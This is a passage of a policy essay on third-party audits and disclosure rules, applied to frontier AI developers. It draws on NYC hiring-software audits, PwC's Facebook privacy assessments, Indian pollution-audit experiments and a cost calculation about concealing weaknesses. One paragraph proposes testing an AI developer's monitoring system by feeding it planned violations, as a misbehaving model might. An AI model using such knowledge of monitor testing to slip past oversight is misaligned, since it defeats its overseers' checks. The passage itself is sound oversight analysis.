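For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published report might use no such software, think the law does not apply, or be ignoring it. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

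In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know an employer has used. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

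A law for frontier developers could avoid much of this, because there are few of them. The regulator could publish a list of every developer that owes a report, with the due date, and require any company that considers itself exempt to explain why. Readers could then tell whether a missing report was overdue or the company had claimed an exemption.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. The settlement required an independent assessor to report on Facebook's privacy controls every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, whose report for February 2015 to February 2017 found the controls effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' privacy.

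In December 2015, during the period PwC's audit covered, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The app had collected the data earlier, so PwC could not have prevented the loss, but its clean conclusion gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. The public saw only redacted copies of the report, which campaigners had obtained.

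PwC's task was to assess the privacy programme as Facebook described it. A company can follow its documented procedure for reviewing outside apps and still let an app take far too much user data. Similarly, an auditor's opinion that an AI developer follows its own framework doesn't show that the framework is adequate.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the terms of its privacy assessments. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. These terms address two weaknesses in PwC's earlier assessments, which relied on Facebook's own account and on its goodwill, but the FTC based them on judgement rather than on experimental evidence that they work.

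### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | Auditors define each term and test actual behaviour | Suggestive, from DSA audits |
| Copied wording | Publish a marked comparison with last year's text | Strong evidence that changes can be informative; untested as a duty |
| Copied wording | The regulator writes to companies about generic passages | Some, from US listed companies |
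| Dependence on the client | Assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck their work | A field experiment in another industry |
| Readers without power | List uncorrected findings and make the regulator respond | Mostly a proposal |
| Penalties for candour | Punish concealment more than disclosed weaknesses | A proposal |

The DSA offers a small test of clearer criteria. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what protecting minors involves. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines, which they had not done the year before. Readers can therefore judge the companies' claims against a common standard. But Pornhub's refusal shows that a clearer standard does not by itself change what a company does.

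Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the algorithm does. An auditor could create accounts for imaginary teenagers and check whether they receive targeted advertising. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly run planned violations through the developer's monitoring system and count how many it catches. This measures the safeguard directly, though the result depends on how well the auditor imitates a real user or a misbehaving model.

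SEC staff regularly write to listed companies to question their filings, and later publish the letters and replies. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied what happened after the staff criticised a company's description of its risks. Companies that had received no letter changed their own descriptions more the following year if the staff had criticised an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. A regulator with a small staff could use the same effect by publishing its objections to one developer's boilerplate, since the other developers would probably read them. The study shows that companies rewrote their text, but not that they improved their safeguards.

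The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

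Under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the separate effect of the repeat measurements is unknown. A second team can also remeasure chimney smoke more easily than it can repeat a judgement about a safety framework.

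Assigning auditors to AI developers at random would be difficult while so few organisations can audit a frontier model and most of them have worked with every major developer. Repeat checks are more practical. After the first auditor reports, a regulator could choose, for example, five of the 60 safety tests behind the audit and hire a second firm to redo them. The first auditor would not know in advance which tests would be repeated, so it would have reason to do them all carefully. PCAOB inspections show that even experienced auditors sometimes sign opinions without enough evidence.

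The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes only those the firm has not fixed to the PCAOB's satisfaction. This gives firms a reason to cooperate and to fix problems. An AI regulator could use a similar delay for weaknesses that create no immediate danger. Someone would still need to act on the published findings, so the law could require the regulator to state within a fixed time whether it accepts the developer's reason for leaving each one open. The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to respond to an audit, which is one reason a service can receive the same negative conclusion two years in a row.

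Candour is harder to encourage because a developer can save money by keeping quiet. Suppose that disclosing a weakness would cost Tarnbrook $20 million in lost sales and legal fees. If it hid the weakness, there would be a 10% chance that somebody found out, and the penalty would then be $50 million on top of the same $20 million. The expected cost of hiding it is:

0.1 × ($50 million + $20 million) = $7 million

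A company that cared only about money would hide the weakness. If repeat audits raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected cost of hiding it would be $35 million, and disclosure would be cheaper. But if the penalty were $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, the expected cost of hiding it at the same 50% chance of discovery would be only $10.5 million, and better detection would not be enough to make disclosure cheaper.

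Legislators could change this calculation by increasing the penalty for concealment or by making disclosure less damaging to the developer. They could do the latter by waiving or lowering fines for a weakness that the developer reports promptly and fixes on time. The waiver should not cover a developer that keeps reporting the same weakness, or one that caused harm by ignoring it, since either could use disclosure to avoid fines for a danger it never intended to remove. Rice and colleagues' results suggest that the incentive problem is real, but they did not test a waiver, and neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act provides one.
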